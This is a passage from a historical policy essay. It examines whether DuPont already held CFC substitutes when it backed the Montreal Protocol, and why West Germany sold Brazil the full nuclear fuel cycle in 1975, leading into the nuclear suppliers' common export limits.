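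The limits on HCFCs affected DuPont more directly. DuPont had planned to meet as much as 40% of future CFC demand with them, and it told Congress that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment. Congress restricted HCFCs anyway in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which included an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute at the time. Scientists had warned as early as 1988 that HCFC-22 might soon become unacceptable, but companies and officials, keen to get substitutes on the market, largely ignored the warning. By 1991 DuPont accepted controls on the most damaging HCFCs but still defended others such as HCFC-123, which had less than 2% of the ozone-depleting effect of CFC-12.

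International limits on HCFCs followed more slowly. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed on a voluntary end to HCFC use by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. In 1992 they adopted a phaseout schedule, but American negotiators got permission for air conditioners in large buildings to use the chemicals until 2030. In 1995 the members settled on a 2020 phaseout, with another ten years to service existing equipment. DuPont and Atochem, the two leading HCFC producers, had lobbied for a long transition and largely got one.

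ICI had less at stake because it had moved more decisively into HFCs, which contain no chlorine. Falkner links this difference in product strategy to a near reversal of governments' positions. The Americans, who had pressed for a strong treaty on CFCs, now defended HCFCs, while most European governments wanted them phased out early. HFCs, however, contribute to global warming.

The phaseout of CFCs eventually went too fast for some of DuPont's customers. The company planned to stop production in 1994, the year American car makers intended to start introducing air conditioners that used HFC-134a. About 140 million cars on the road still needed a CFC refrigerant. The car makers lobbied the government, which asked DuPont to keep making CFCs for another year.

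## Did DuPont already hold substitutes when it changed sides?

A common explanation for DuPont's change of position is that the company already had replacements for CFCs and wanted a treaty so that it could sell them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers "had already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives". The economist Eugenie Dugoua quotes him in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023) and cites another economist, Geoffrey Heal, for a similar view. If this explanation is right, DuPont is a poor guide to how other firms will respond to controls, because few firms have a replacement ready when a government proposes a limit.

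The political scientist Roger Pielke reports in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement for Freon in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. The company also applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives just before and after the signing of the Montreal Protocol. In 1988 the head of its Freon division spoke of "a billion-pound market out there". Pielke concludes that it is "no wonder" DuPont supported regulation.

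The quotation is from 1988 and many of the patent applications are from around 1987, so they are better evidence of what DuPont expected after it changed its position than of what it had in 1986. The 1976 identification and the 1980 patent are stronger evidence of early readiness. Pielke doesn't claim that the substitutes were finished. He agrees with Karen Litfin, who wrote a book on ozone policy, that this was a chicken-and-egg problem, because "without regulation there could be no substitutes" and many people thought there could be no regulation without the promise of substitutes.

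### What the 1980 patent covered

A process patent covers one way of making a chemical, so a competitor can still make it another way. DuPont was not the only company that knew how to make HFC-134a. ICI first applied in Britain in May 1977 to patent a route using hydrogen and a palladium catalyst, and Canada issued a patent for it in 1982. When the European Patent Office searched for earlier work relevant to another HFC-134a process, it listed patents from 1949 and 1961, along with one dated January 1982 by William Gumprecht, a DuPont chemist. Gumprecht's is probably the patent that Pielke dates to 1980, since an office usually takes a year or two to grant one.

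DuPont was still looking for better ways to make the chemical when it announced the phaseout. It applied for an American patent on an improved process on 24 February 1988, a month before the announcement. That process, described in *Gas-Phase Fluorination Process* (Manzer 1992), reacts hydrogen fluoride with a related chlorine compound over a metal catalyst. On 24 February 1989 the company filed for a patent on another method, described in *Process for Manufacture of 1,1,1,2-Tetrafluoroethane* (Gumprecht). These filings make it unlikely that DuPont considered the manufacturing problem solved, but they don't prove that the 1980 process was inadequate, because companies keep improving processes that already work.

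### Parson's objection

Ted Parson, a law professor who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, calls the story of ready substitutes "simply erroneous". In a reply that Grist published, he grants that once CFCs came under suspicion in 1974, any competent chemist could list a couple of dozen similar compounds that would do less harm to ozone. After a few years of research, DuPont, ICI, Allied, Atochem and a few others had confirmed that they could synthesise these compounds and had begun to measure basic properties, such as how vapour pressure changes with temperature.

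According to Parson, DuPont said in a 1979 report that alternatives to CFCs were possible in principle, but that all of them had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much and would need ten years of research. The threat of broad regulation then receded, and the companies stopped their research programmes within a year. DuPont had done no more research by mid-1986, when it repeated the same message at an EPA workshop on alternatives. Most of the audience in 1979 had concluded that substitutes would be very hard to develop, but environmental advocates and EPA officials now persuaded people that, on the same facts, a few more years of work and a higher price would probably be enough to produce them.

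Parson dates the key breakthroughs to early 1988 and later, after governments had agreed to cut CFCs by half. There were many, each for a particular chemical in a particular use. He traces the story that DuPont already had a substitute to a 1993 article that drew on interviews with ICI executives. They said that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough and that the American delegation had pushed the treaty through to help DuPont against its European competitors. ICI had suspected this at the time, but a competitor's suspicion is weak evidence of what DuPont had developed.

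The fact that DuPont stopped its research around 1980 does not show whether it already had a good substitute. Even a company that had one would have stopped work on it if customers could keep buying a much cheaper CFC. But the halt does mean that DuPont made little progress between then and 1986.

Companies resumed serious work in 1986 and had viable products within a few years, so the substitutes were probably fairly close already. The companies knew the candidates and had some idea of how to make them, which saved them years of searching. The disagreement with Parson is mostly about what counts as "available", but he goes too far when he says that DuPont's support for limits in 1986 was "not a bit about availability of alternatives". Maxwell and Briscoe found that the prospect of more profitable chemicals mattered to the company, and that it had by then identified promising ones.

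### From a molecule to a product

Chemists had patented some HCFCs and HFCs as early as the 1930s, according to Dugoua. The difficulty was adapting them to the many uses of CFCs. HFC-134a, HCFC-141b and HCFC-123 looked best because their vapour pressures were close to those of CFC-11 and CFC-12, so manufacturers could hope to use them with little change to their equipment. But no company had commercial experience with any of the three, and each needed work on toxicity, production methods and performance in use.

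Toxicity was the least predictable part of developing substitutes. Joseph Steed of DuPont told the Los Angeles Times in March 1988 that a slight change in a compound could greatly change its toxicity. HFC-134a was still being tested, and DuPont estimated that alternatives for the key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away. In 1986 it had also estimated about five years, so the expected completion date was now a year and a half later.

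DuPont had reason to be pessimistic in public, because regulators tend to allow more time when a replacement is far off. But others were cautious too. In August 1988 The Christian Science Monitor reported that no company had found a substitute that matched CFCs for efficiency or durability.

A refrigerant also has to work with the rest of the machine. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, recount that car makers jointly tested HFC-134a for compatibility with the materials and lubricants in their air conditioners. The car makers then announced together that they would adopt it as soon as it was available, although regulators had not finished approving it and nobody was yet producing it commercially. The announcement gave the chemical companies the confidence to invest. They would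 have needed that reassurance less if they had already had a finished product.

The last obstacle was price. In 1987 a team of experts from five countries, assembled by the EPA, estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs. CFCs then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram, which implies roughly $4 to $9 a kilogram for the new chemicals.

Some substitutes were available. Companies already made HCFC-22 on a large scale, and most home air conditioners used it. They made HCFC-142b on a small scale, but its properties differed too much from those of CFCs for use in existing refrigeration equipment. Companies could also use much less CFC without new chemicals. Car mechanics routinely vented leftover refrigerant because it was cheap, and the EPA's experts thought recovery and recycling would cost less than the new chemicals and take less time to introduce.

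This helps explain how governments could agree in 1987 to a 50% cut without a finished replacement for CFC-12. The first reductions were cheap, and only the later ones, especially in refrigeration and air conditioning, required new molecules. Sunstein's claim is therefore partly right about the original treaty, but it poorly describes the complete phaseout that DuPont endorsed in 1988.

### What the patent record adds

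Recollections and company statements can't establish how much research took place before the treaty, so Dugoua counted patents and scientific articles. She began with 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Twelve came from a December 1988 study financed by the chemical industry, and two from histories of the treaty. She searched 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million articles for every name of each molecule (HCFC-22 has 39 other names). She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of the molecules.

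Research on these chemicals might have grown after 1987 even without a treaty. To allow for this, Dugoua compared them with hazardous air pollutants, a group of industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that American law controls for reasons unrelated to ozone. For her main estimate she chose the 28 pollutants whose counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. The calculation, known as difference-in-differences, is in essence:

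effect = (substitutes after − substitutes before) − (pollutants after − pollutants before)

She also adjusted for the documents' subjects, so that a boom in one industry would not distort the result. Her patent data for this comparison stop at 1992 because new rules on the pollutants themselves might have affected later research on them.

The average substitute gained about 21 patents a year relative to the pollutants, an increase of almost 400% on the previous average of 5.4. For articles, Dugoua's introduction gives an increase of 500%, but her detailed results give 576%, or about 13 extra articles a year on a base of 2.19. The difference becomes statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles. Patents mentioning HFC-134a rose from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990. Lubricant patents, rare among the earlier filings, became common,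 which fits the car makers' concern about compatibility.

About 40% of the patents mention more than one of the molecules, so the first method counts them more than once. Dugoua therefore made a second estimate that treated all 14 substitutes as one. She compared them with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of pollutants chosen to match the substitutes' record up to 1985. She found 84 extra patents a year (an increase of about 135%) and 49 extra articles a year (177%). These smaller figures are probably safer to rely on. All of the estimates come from the working paper, dated three days before the *Review of Economics and Statistics* accepted the study. The journal version (Dugoua 2025) also concludes that the treaty increased research on substitutes.

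Dugoua's most useful test for the DuPont question uses the timing of patent applications. Once governments signed the treaty, companies that had secretly developed substitutes around 1980 would have had a strong reason to patent them before a competitor did, and applications would have jumped within months. Instead, monthly applications rose gradually over the next two years. DuPont and Allied followed the same pattern, with most of their applications coming after 1989. But Dugoua also reports that in the weeks after the signing, both companies applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably did have a head start on some technologies.

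The test is evidence against the kind of secret breakthrough that ICI's executives described. It is weaker evidence against Pielke's argument, which relies on a patent that DuPont had already published. It also cannot detect manufacturing know-how that a company never patents. Dugoua argues that secrets were hard to keep in this business because customers had to help test the products, but that applies more to a refrigerant's performance than to the conditions inside a reactor.

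The estimated increase doesn't isolate the effect of the 1987 agreement, because it covers everything that followed the signing, including the stricter amendments of 1990 and 1992 and the domestic laws that put them into effect. It may also include the effect of new ozone science. Dugoua found that patents rose sharply for most of the substitutes whose uses consumers never see, which makes public pressure an unlikely cause, but companies could tell from the new science that tougher rules were coming. Most of her list dates from December 1988, so it over-represents molecules that companies were already pursuing by then. Candidates they had studied in the 1970s and abandoned would be missing, which could understate earlier activity and exaggerate the increase.

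Patents could also have surged even if DuPont already had a good product, since companies patent new uses and formulations of old chemicals. The patent record is strong evidence that most of the patented work came after the treaty, but we can't tell from it how far DuPont had got with HFC-134a in 1986. The unfinished toxicity tests are better evidence of that.

### What DuPont held

In 1986 DuPont had a short list of candidate molecules, at least one patented way of making the most promising one, and chemists who had worked on the problem before. It also had customers who would look to it for a replacement. It could therefore credibly expect to lead the market that regulation would create. That expectation proved reasonable, since DuPont and Allied were the quickest to start patenting substitutes after the treaty and the most active in doing so.

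DuPont acted more like a firm that expected to develop a substitute than one that already had one. A firm with a replacement ready to ship would normally want governments to ban the old chemical soon, before its competitors could catch up, but DuPont did not press for a faster timetable until 1991. This caution would be hard to explain if DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough, though the argument isn't conclusive because the company may also have wanted time to get more use out of its CFC factories.

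A firm that has a substitute and a firm that only expects to have one would both need regulation to create the market, but the second firm's substitute could still fail its safety tests or lose the race to a competitor's. The invented chemical firm from the profit test earns 200 on the old product and would earn 300 on the substitute under a common rule. If the substitute might fail and leave the firm with nothing, the rule pays on average only when the chance of success is at least two in three. That threshold falls to 40% if, without a common rule, there is a 50% chance that the firm's own government will act alone, in which case a successful substitute would earn 100. A credible threat of regulation can therefore lead a firm to support a common rule while its substitute is still in the laboratory, which is roughly where HFC-134a was in 1986.

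## Why did West Germany's reactor industry sell Brazil the full fuel cycle?

Brazil wanted the dangerous technology itself from West Germany's reactor makers, whereas most of DuPont's customers would accept a refrigerant that did less harm to ozone. West Germany and Brazil signed an agreement in Bonn on 27 June 1975. Kraftwerk Union (KWU), a joint venture of Siemens and AEG, was to supply up to eight nuclear power stations by 1990. German companies would also help Brazil enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel, train engineers and prospect for uranium ore, some of which would go to West Germany.

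No country had sold a developing country the whole fuel cycle before. Brazil's military government had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It also claimed the right to set off "peaceful" nuclear explosions. West Germany had ratified the treaty only eight weeks before the deal.

Estimates of the contract's value differ widely. In *From Bonn with love*, Bandarra (2021) puts it at about DM 12 billion over 15 years and describes it as the largest export deal in German history. In *Atoms for Brazil, dangers for all*, Gall (1976) estimated the cost of the reactors at $2 billion for two and $8 billion for eight. At his exchange rate of about three marks to the dollar, DM 12 billion was about $4 billion, enough for four reactors at his prices.

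The figures vary mainly because the agreement was a framework, not a firm order for eight reactors. German banks had arranged loans for the first two. Nobody could confidently price the later ones, because the cost of a reactor had risen from $300 per kilowatt of capacity in 1970 to $1,135 in 1975. At the 1975 price, Brazil's target of 10,000 megawatts would have cost over $11 billion.

The weapons risk came from the enrichment and reprocessing plants. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. The reactors KWU sold need roughly 3% and a bomb typically needs about 90%, but the same kind of plant can produce both. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent fuel, and plutonium can be used in a bomb without enrichment. A country that has only reactors must buy its fuel, and its plutonium remains in highly radioactive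 spent fuel.

### KWU's order book

According to Patti and Spektor's *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency* (2020), KWU was in a severe cash crisis and the unions were pressing it to find markets abroad. Peter Hermes, the Foreign Office official who led the negotiations with Brazil, said domestic demand accounted for only 40% of the nuclear industry's business. Protests against a planned power station at Wyhl, in the south-west, suggested that domestic orders might become harder to get. Gall reports that the Brazilian deal would secure 13,000 jobs at KWU and bring contracts to about 300 German firms.

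Competition for foreign reactor orders was fierce. Siemens had developed its reactor under licence from Westinghouse, the world's largest manufacturer. Westinghouse suspended the licence in 1970, after Siemens and AEG formed KWU to compete with it abroad. Westinghouse needed exports too, because American utilities ordered only seven reactors in 1975, while customers elsewhere ordered 18. There were few customers, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expected just four countries, Brazil, India, Iran and Mexico, to account for more than half of the developing world's nuclear capacity by 2000.

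KWU could not rely on winning by price. In 1971 Westinghouse had won the contract for Brazil's first nuclear power station, Angra 1, with the lowest bid and financing from the US government's export bank. Vendors often sold their first reactors in a country at a loss, and governments covered part of that loss. When Siemens sold a reactor to Argentina, for example, the West German government gave the buyer a five-year interest-free loan. For KWU's first two Brazilian plants, five German banks lent $1 billion on easy terms, and the West German government took on the financial risk.

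The American government also weakened its own companies' position. The US Atomic Energy Commission supplied most of the enriched uranium used outside the communist countries. In the summer of 1974 it stopped signing new contracts because its plants could not meet the expected demand. It also made existing contracts conditional for 45 foreign reactors, including two in Brazil and ten in West Germany. A Westinghouse spokesman said that until then the company had thought Brazil's next orders were pretty well locked up.

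Gall doubts that the cutoff prompted Brazil's talks with West Germany, and the dates support him. According to Patti and Spektor, the talks began in February 1974, months before the cutoff. The American ambassador in Brazil made the same point in the State Department's *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State*, adding that officials who already favoured the Germans might have exaggerated America's unreliability. The cutoff still gave Brazil a good reason to want its own enrichment plant and made Westinghouse's offer less attractive.

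West Germany had no uranium and hoped to get some from Brazil, which was a gamble. In 1975 Brazil reported a find of 50,000 tons of ore, but two months later an official estimate cut the figure to 1,500.

### The offer that won the contract

American law barred Westinghouse from selling enrichment or reprocessing technology. France offered reactors, with fuel from a European consortium, but would not sell its enrichment technology. West Germany was willing to include both enrichment and reprocessing plants. According to the State Department's *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*, German officials told an American delegation in the spring of 1975 that Brazil would not buy the reactors without these plants. The Americans warned that the sale would put pressure on other suppliers to offer sensitive nuclear technology as a "sweetener" for reactor orders.

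The German officials said this while resisting a delay, so they had an interest in describing Brazil as inflexible. Brazil had bought Angra 1 without either plant. It might have bought more reactors that way if every vendor had refused to sell the plants, because it imported almost all of its oil and the price had just quadrupled. But the American ambassador thought Brazil also wanted an independent fuel supply, a high-technology industry and the option of building a nuclear explosive, which reactors alone would not have provided.

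Once one vendor had offered the technology, the others had little chance. General Electric and Westinghouse told the American embassy that they did not expect to be the main contractor for any of the eight reactors. As in the invented two-vendor game, the vendor that offered the technology took nearly all the business, but here the American vendors withheld it because their government required them to.

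KWU sold reactors and seems to have valued the sensitive technology mainly as a way to win reactor orders. It would have kept most of its trade under a ban on selling that technology that applied to all suppliers, as long as customers still wanted reactors, but it could have lost the whole Brazilian order if only West German companies were bound.

### The jet nozzle

Brazil's first choice for enrichment was the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates uranium isotopes by weight. West Germany had developed it with Britain and the Netherlands through the Urenco consortium, and both partners refused to let Brazil have it. Bandarra also reports that Hermes thought centrifuges too dangerous to sell because they could produce weapons-grade uranium.

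Patti and Spektor say that American pressure in early 1975 made Bonn withdraw the centrifuge. But they also report that Bonn had decided against exporting it months earlier and had not told the Brazilians, perhaps for fear of losing the contract. American pressure was therefore probably not the main cause.

Bonn offered the jet nozzle process instead. In this process, uranium gas mixed with a much lighter gas flows at high speed around a tight curve. The heavier uranium isotope moves slightly further outwards, so a blade can split the stream into two parts, one slightly richer in uranium-235. Each pass enriches the uranium very little, so a plant needs many stages and a great deal of electricity. A team under Erwin Becker at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre had developed the process as far as a pilot plant.

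The nozzle needed a much larger plant to become commercial. According to Bandarra, West Germany could not build one at home because of limits it had accepted in 1954 in return for full sovereignty. The nozzle was Brazil's second choice, but under the agreement the country's new state nuclear company, Nuclebrás, would pay to develop the process on an industrial scale, which would show the Germans whether their invention worked.

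German officials presented the nozzle's inefficiency as a safety feature. Hermes argued that Brazil would find it difficult to use such a process for military purposes. South Africa, which had obtained a licence for the technology in 1974, later adapted it to make weapons-grade uranium.

### Did the vendor drive the policy?

KWU wanted the contract because it needed orders. Bandarra gives three domestic reasons why the government approved it over the objections of its closest allies. It wanted to strengthen the governing coalition of Social Democrats and Free Democrats, increase West Germany's share of the world nuclear market, and make the jet nozzle commercially viable. The third reason emerged only during the negotiations, once the centrifuge was ruled out.

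The coalition was weak because Chancellor Willy Brandt had resigned in 1974 after one of his advisers turned out to be an East German spy. His successor, Helmut Schmidt, needed jobs and union support during an economic crisis. The government expected more than 100,000 hires over 15 years, though Bandarra's source for this figure is a letter from a nuclear industry association, which had an incentive to estimate high.

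The government was divided. The economy and research ministries wanted to transfer more technology, while the Foreign Office wanted more restrictions, according to work by the historian William Gray that Bandarra summarises. *Roots of animosity* (Hilfrich, 2014) found that the Foreign Office was itself split. Within the ministry, the trade section, which Hermes had long headed, supported the sale most strongly, while the political section was sceptical.

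Hellmuth Roth, the Foreign Office's disarmament specialist, warned in February 1975 that the planned inspections were inadequate. He wrote again before the signing, calling it a "self-delusion" to think the sale was compatible with non-proliferation. The foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, suggested consultations, but they never took place. In November, five months after the signing, officials shelved Roth's memorandum as no longer urgent.

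There is some evidence that the industry drove the policy. In March 1975 the United States asked Bonn to wait until the supplier countries agreed on common rules. The German ambassador replied in a note that "in view of the legitimate interests of our nuclear industry" the agreement should not be delayed any longer (*Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*). The industry also pressed Schmidt to go ahead when the Americans renewed their objections after the 1976 election. In March 1977 Schmidt told the American secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, that he would lose face before parliament and "our industry" if he did not carry out the contract.

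But the government had been promoting nuclear exports to Brazil since before KWU existed. Brandt, then foreign minister, offered Brazil nuclear technology during a visit in 1968. Around the same time, the finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, proposed secretly installing an enrichment plant there, but Brazil declined under American pressure. As chancellor, Brandt personally lobbied Yugoslavia's leader for a KWU bid. A government-funded centre had developed the jet nozzle, and taxpayers had put about DM 15 billion into nuclear research.

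The government therefore looks more like KWU's partner than a regulator that gave in to its lobbying. Both wanted the order, and the officials who put non-proliferation first lost the internal argument. Bandarra and Hilfrich work mainly from government archives, which are better evidence of what ministers wanted than of what KWU asked for in private. KWU may have pushed harder than these records show, but the records do not support the claim that it dictated the policy.

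The companies were willing to accept a restriction when staying outside it would hurt their business more. In 1969, part of the industry had urged Bonn to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An article in a magazine close to the nuclear companies argued that delay would damage their competitiveness far more than signing, because West Germany could lose access to imported nuclear materials and foreign partners.

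### Ford and Carter

The Ford administration at first objected through officials below the top level. Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked the Germans in March 1975 to delay the sensitive parts of the sale. He also questioned why Brazil would need a reprocessing plant when the United States, with over 50 reactors, had none in operation. Senator John Pastore was angrier, saying the agreement would make a mockery of the Monroe Doctrine, the old American policy of keeping European powers out of the Western Hemisphere.

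Secretary of State Henry Kissinger did not want to quarrel with two allies over the sale, and he feared that France would take the order if West Germany gave it up. "We are not a nonproliferation agency," he told his staff in June 1975. When the West German president visited Washington that month, Ford did not mention Brazil.

Kissinger became more critical as Congress grew more hostile. In May 1976 he told Genscher that perhaps suppliers should not sell any reprocessing plants, though he did not try to stop the Brazilian contract. That November, after Ford lost the election, the United States offered Brazil economic aid and nuclear fuel if it would give up the sensitive technology. According to Patti and Spektor, Brazilian officials signalled that they might accept a moratorium.

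Jimmy Carter had campaigned on stopping the sale. His vice-president elect, Walter Mondale, privately asked Schmidt to hold off until the inauguration, and Schmidt agreed. In February 1977 Hermes went to Washington and refused to discuss changes to the contract. The Americans suggested guaranteeing Brazil's supply of enriched uranium so that it would not need its own plants. Hermes doubted that the United States would deliver, and objected that American uranium would compete with Urenco's planned sales to Brazil.

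By then the press had reported Mondale's private talks with Schmidt, and every further delay made it look as if Bonn was taking orders from Washington. Schmidt had the blueprints for the plants sent to Brazil before Carter announced his nuclear policy on 7 April. In June Bonn gave up further exports of reprocessing plants but exempted the contract with Brazil. Hilfrich concludes that Carter's public pressure was counterproductive, and Schmidt's earlier willingness to wait supports this.

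### The safeguards

The Germans' main defence of the sale was that Brazil had accepted safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA tries to detect the diversion of nuclear material. In February 1976, with American support, the IAEA approved a safeguards agreement with Brazil and West Germany, the first to cover enrichment in a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement covered German know-how as well as the plants and materials that Germany supplied, so if Brazil used German technology to build another plant, inspectors were meant to have access to it too.

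Schmidt claimed that Brazil had thereby taken on greater duties than the treaty would have imposed. This was arguably true of know-how. But a country without nuclear weapons that joins the treaty accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities and gives up nuclear explosives of every kind. Brazil accepted safeguards only on what came from the German deal, so plants it developed independently were not subject to inspection.

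It was hard to decide whether a plant was independent of German technology. Engineers trained on the jet nozzle might later build something of their own, and inspectors would have to show that they had used German knowledge. Gall quotes a semi-official Brazilian commentary suggesting that Brazil could develop its own technology as its technicians became familiar with the nozzle. He adds that the IAEA could only report a violation to the United Nations Security Council.

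The Dutch government was also dissatisfied. Urenco was to supply fuel to the Brazilian reactors until the nozzle plant was ready, and the Dutch initially refused to approve the deliveries unless Brazil joined the treaty. In 1978 the Urenco partners agreed that the resulting plutonium would be stored in Brazil under West German supervision.

### Equal treatment and commercial jealousy

Bonn also argued that refusing the technology to Brazil would be unfair. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers had not kept their promise to work towards disarmament. Genscher accused the Americans of "technological colonialism". Warren Christopher, a senior official in Carter's State Department, replied that the United States would accept such discrimination if it prevented a nuclear catastrophe.

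The complaint about disarmament was fair, but the argument from the treaty was weak, because Brazil had not signed it and was claiming the benefit without accepting the obligations. A rule against selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to anyone would also have answered much of the objection about discrimination, though countries that already had such plants would have kept their advantage.

Many Germans suspected that the Americans simply wanted the order for themselves. In March 1975 Hermes warned that if Bonn gave way, it might lose the contract without helping non-proliferation, because American companies could step in. The Brazilian press took a similar view, and the American ambassador complained that it treated American concern about weapons as a cover for commercial resentment.

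The best evidence for this suspicion is an episode Gall describes. In April 1975 four State Department officials went to Bonn to argue against selling enrichment technology to Brazil. When they returned, he writes, they learned that Bechtel, a large American engineering company, had offered Brazil the same kind of technology two weeks earlier in a last attempt to stop the German deal.

Patti and Spektor confirm that Bechtel offered Brazil power stations and an enrichment plant in early 1975, and say that Westinghouse had proposed a similar package in January. They add that the State Department intervened at once to say it would not permit the transfer. They are only partly independent of Gall, since they cite him along with Patti's own doctoral thesis. They do not repeat the detail about the four officials, so Gall is the source for the neat timing. But it is fairly safe to conclude that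 American companies tried to sell Brazil what their government was asking West Germany to withhold.

The episode doesn't show that the American government was acting for those companies. It blocked their offers, and its delegation in Bonn had asked the Germans to delay only the enrichment and reprocessing plants, so KWU could have gone ahead with the reactors, the part of the contract Westinghouse most wanted. The German and American vendors behaved alike when they pursued the same customer. Their governments' different rules largely explain why KWU sold the full fuel cycle and the American companies did not.

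### What was built

The nuclear industry got much less from the agreement than it had expected. Only one of the eight reactors, Angra 2, was completed, and it did not start operating until 2000. Hilfrich attributes the failure partly to Brazil's financial difficulties, which had effectively halted the agreement by the end of the 1970s. Bandarra dates the slowdown to the 1980s and blames changing priorities in both countries. Neither says the American campaign stopped the agreement.

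The jet nozzle never became commercially viable. Brazil, still without the full fuel cycle it had been promised, began its own programme in 1978.

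## How did rival nuclear vendors come to accept common limits?

Kissinger had feared that France would take the Brazilian order if West Germany gave it up. France was selling the same kind of technology, and in the mid-1970s it agreed to supply reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar, 2019) uses American, French and Indian archives to show that the French and West German governments worried less than the US government about the spread of nuclear weapons and more about their industries. Yet by 1978 France had dropped both deals, and France and West Germany had promised to sell no more reprocessing plants.

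In Germany, KWU had used sensitive nuclear technology to win reactor orders for itself. The French industry was divided differently. The Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the state's atomic energy agency, ran the fuel cycle and had a near monopoly over nuclear export policy. Framatome built reactors, while Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles (SGN), an engineering company that worked closely with the CEA, was to build the reprocessing plants. Framatome had little directly at stake in SGN's contracts.

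Reprocessing plants were also a small business. Press reports at the time put the price of the Pakistani plant at about $150 million. At the prices Gall gives for Brazil, one large reactor cost about $1 billion, as much as six or seven such plants.

### South Korea and Pakistan

South Korea became interested in reprocessing in 1969, when the Nixon administration told its Asian allies to do more for their own defence. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, recounts that President Park Chung-hee wanted at least the ability to build a bomb quickly. His government approached Canada for heavy-water reactors, which suit plutonium production, and France for a reprocessing plant. American intelligence analysts thought South Korea could have a weapon within ten years.

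Washington first suggested a reprocessing centre that several countries would share. Seoul liked the idea, partly because it hoped to play the suppliers off against each other, so the Americans turned to the suppliers instead. By the end of October 1975 France had agreed to withdraw its offer in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and the United States threatened to cut off funding for reactors it had already sold and to end all nuclear trade. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

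These threats worked because South Korea wanted power stations more than the plant. France still did fairly well. It had asked for compensation for the lost contract, and Framatome sold South Korea two reactors a few years later.

Pakistan had fewer reactors on order and so less to lose. It signed an agreement with France for a reprocessing plant in March 1976, almost two years after India's nuclear test and two months after the main suppliers had settled on common guidelines. That June Congress passed the Symington amendment, which barred American aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing plants without inspections of all their nuclear facilities. In August the Ford administration pressed France to give up the sale. France did not withdraw until 1978, after Pakistan refused a redesign that would have kept the plant from producing pure plutonium.

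The cancellation did not stop Pakistan from acquiring nuclear weapons. *German Nuclear Export Policy and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Krause, 2005) describes how Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist, stole enrichment technology from Urenco's poorly guarded programme at Almelo in the Netherlands. No limit on vendors' sales would have prevented this theft.

### The talks in London

Exporters had tried to agree on rules before. From 1971, members and prospective members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in Vienna as the Zangger Committee. They drew up a "trigger list" of goods whose export would require IAEA safeguards. According to Sarkar, the committee aimed to keep uncontrolled trade from spreading weapons and to prevent any exporter from gaining a competitive advantage over another. France had not signed the treaty and stayed out, so French vendors could undercut everyone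 who followed the list.

After India's nuclear test, the United States set out to bring France into an agreement on common limits. An American government study of December 1974 warned that as American dominance of the market declined, customers could turn to suppliers with looser controls. Between the late 1960s and the late 1970s, France's share of nuclear plant exports to the non-communist world rose from 5.5% to 18%, and West Germany's from 7.5% to 20%.

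The Brazilian deal sped up talks among the suppliers. In the spring of 1975, German officials told an American delegation that a common rule did not look very likely. The delegation thought Bonn might still wait if the suppliers were about to meet, and it urged Washington to send invitations within days, according to the State Department telegram on the talks. Seven countries then met secretly in London through 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan.

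In January 1976 the vendor countries adopted guidelines, which a larger group of fifteen countries published through the IAEA in 1978. Sellers were to require safeguards on any trigger-list exports, get the buyer's promise not to use them in any nuclear explosive, and exercise restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, which still allowed some sales. George Vest, who negotiated for the United States, reported that the French and Germans had agreed in principle to restrict sensitive nuclear technology, but that plants countries built themselves or kept outside inspection remained a danger.

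Gall adds that the London suppliers seemed to be adopting as standard the safeguards on know-how that Brazil had accepted. This suited West Germany, which had already imposed them on Brazil, because its competitors would now have to impose them on their own customers.

The Europeans seem to have been in a similar position to the two hypothetical reactor vendors. Both vendors would gain from a common rule, but either one that withheld the technology alone could also lose the reactor order to a rival that offered it. Until such a rule was in force, the European governments saw American calls for restraint as an attempt to undo their commercial gains.

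The companies themselves were not persuaded. Sarkar records that the industry resented the London group because it expected offended customers to cancel orders. At a conference in Iran in April 1977, industry representatives from America and elsewhere joined officials from developing countries in criticising Carter's policy. These complaints suggest that the companies preferred rules that would not offend their customers.

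### A secret promise to Iran

West Germany soon showed that a large enough customer could weaken a common rule. On 4 July 1976, five months after the guidelines, it signed a nuclear agreement with Iran that covered two KWU reactors. The text mentioned only "cooperation" on the fuel cycle, which was vague enough to avoid another quarrel with the Americans. But the Shah also wanted enrichment and reprocessing plants, and he offered German industry huge orders. The Wilson Center's *West Germany's Secret Nuclear Assistance to Iran* reports that Bonn compromised. In secret letters, it said it was prepared to help Iran build such plants once several power stations were running, in ten years at the earliest.

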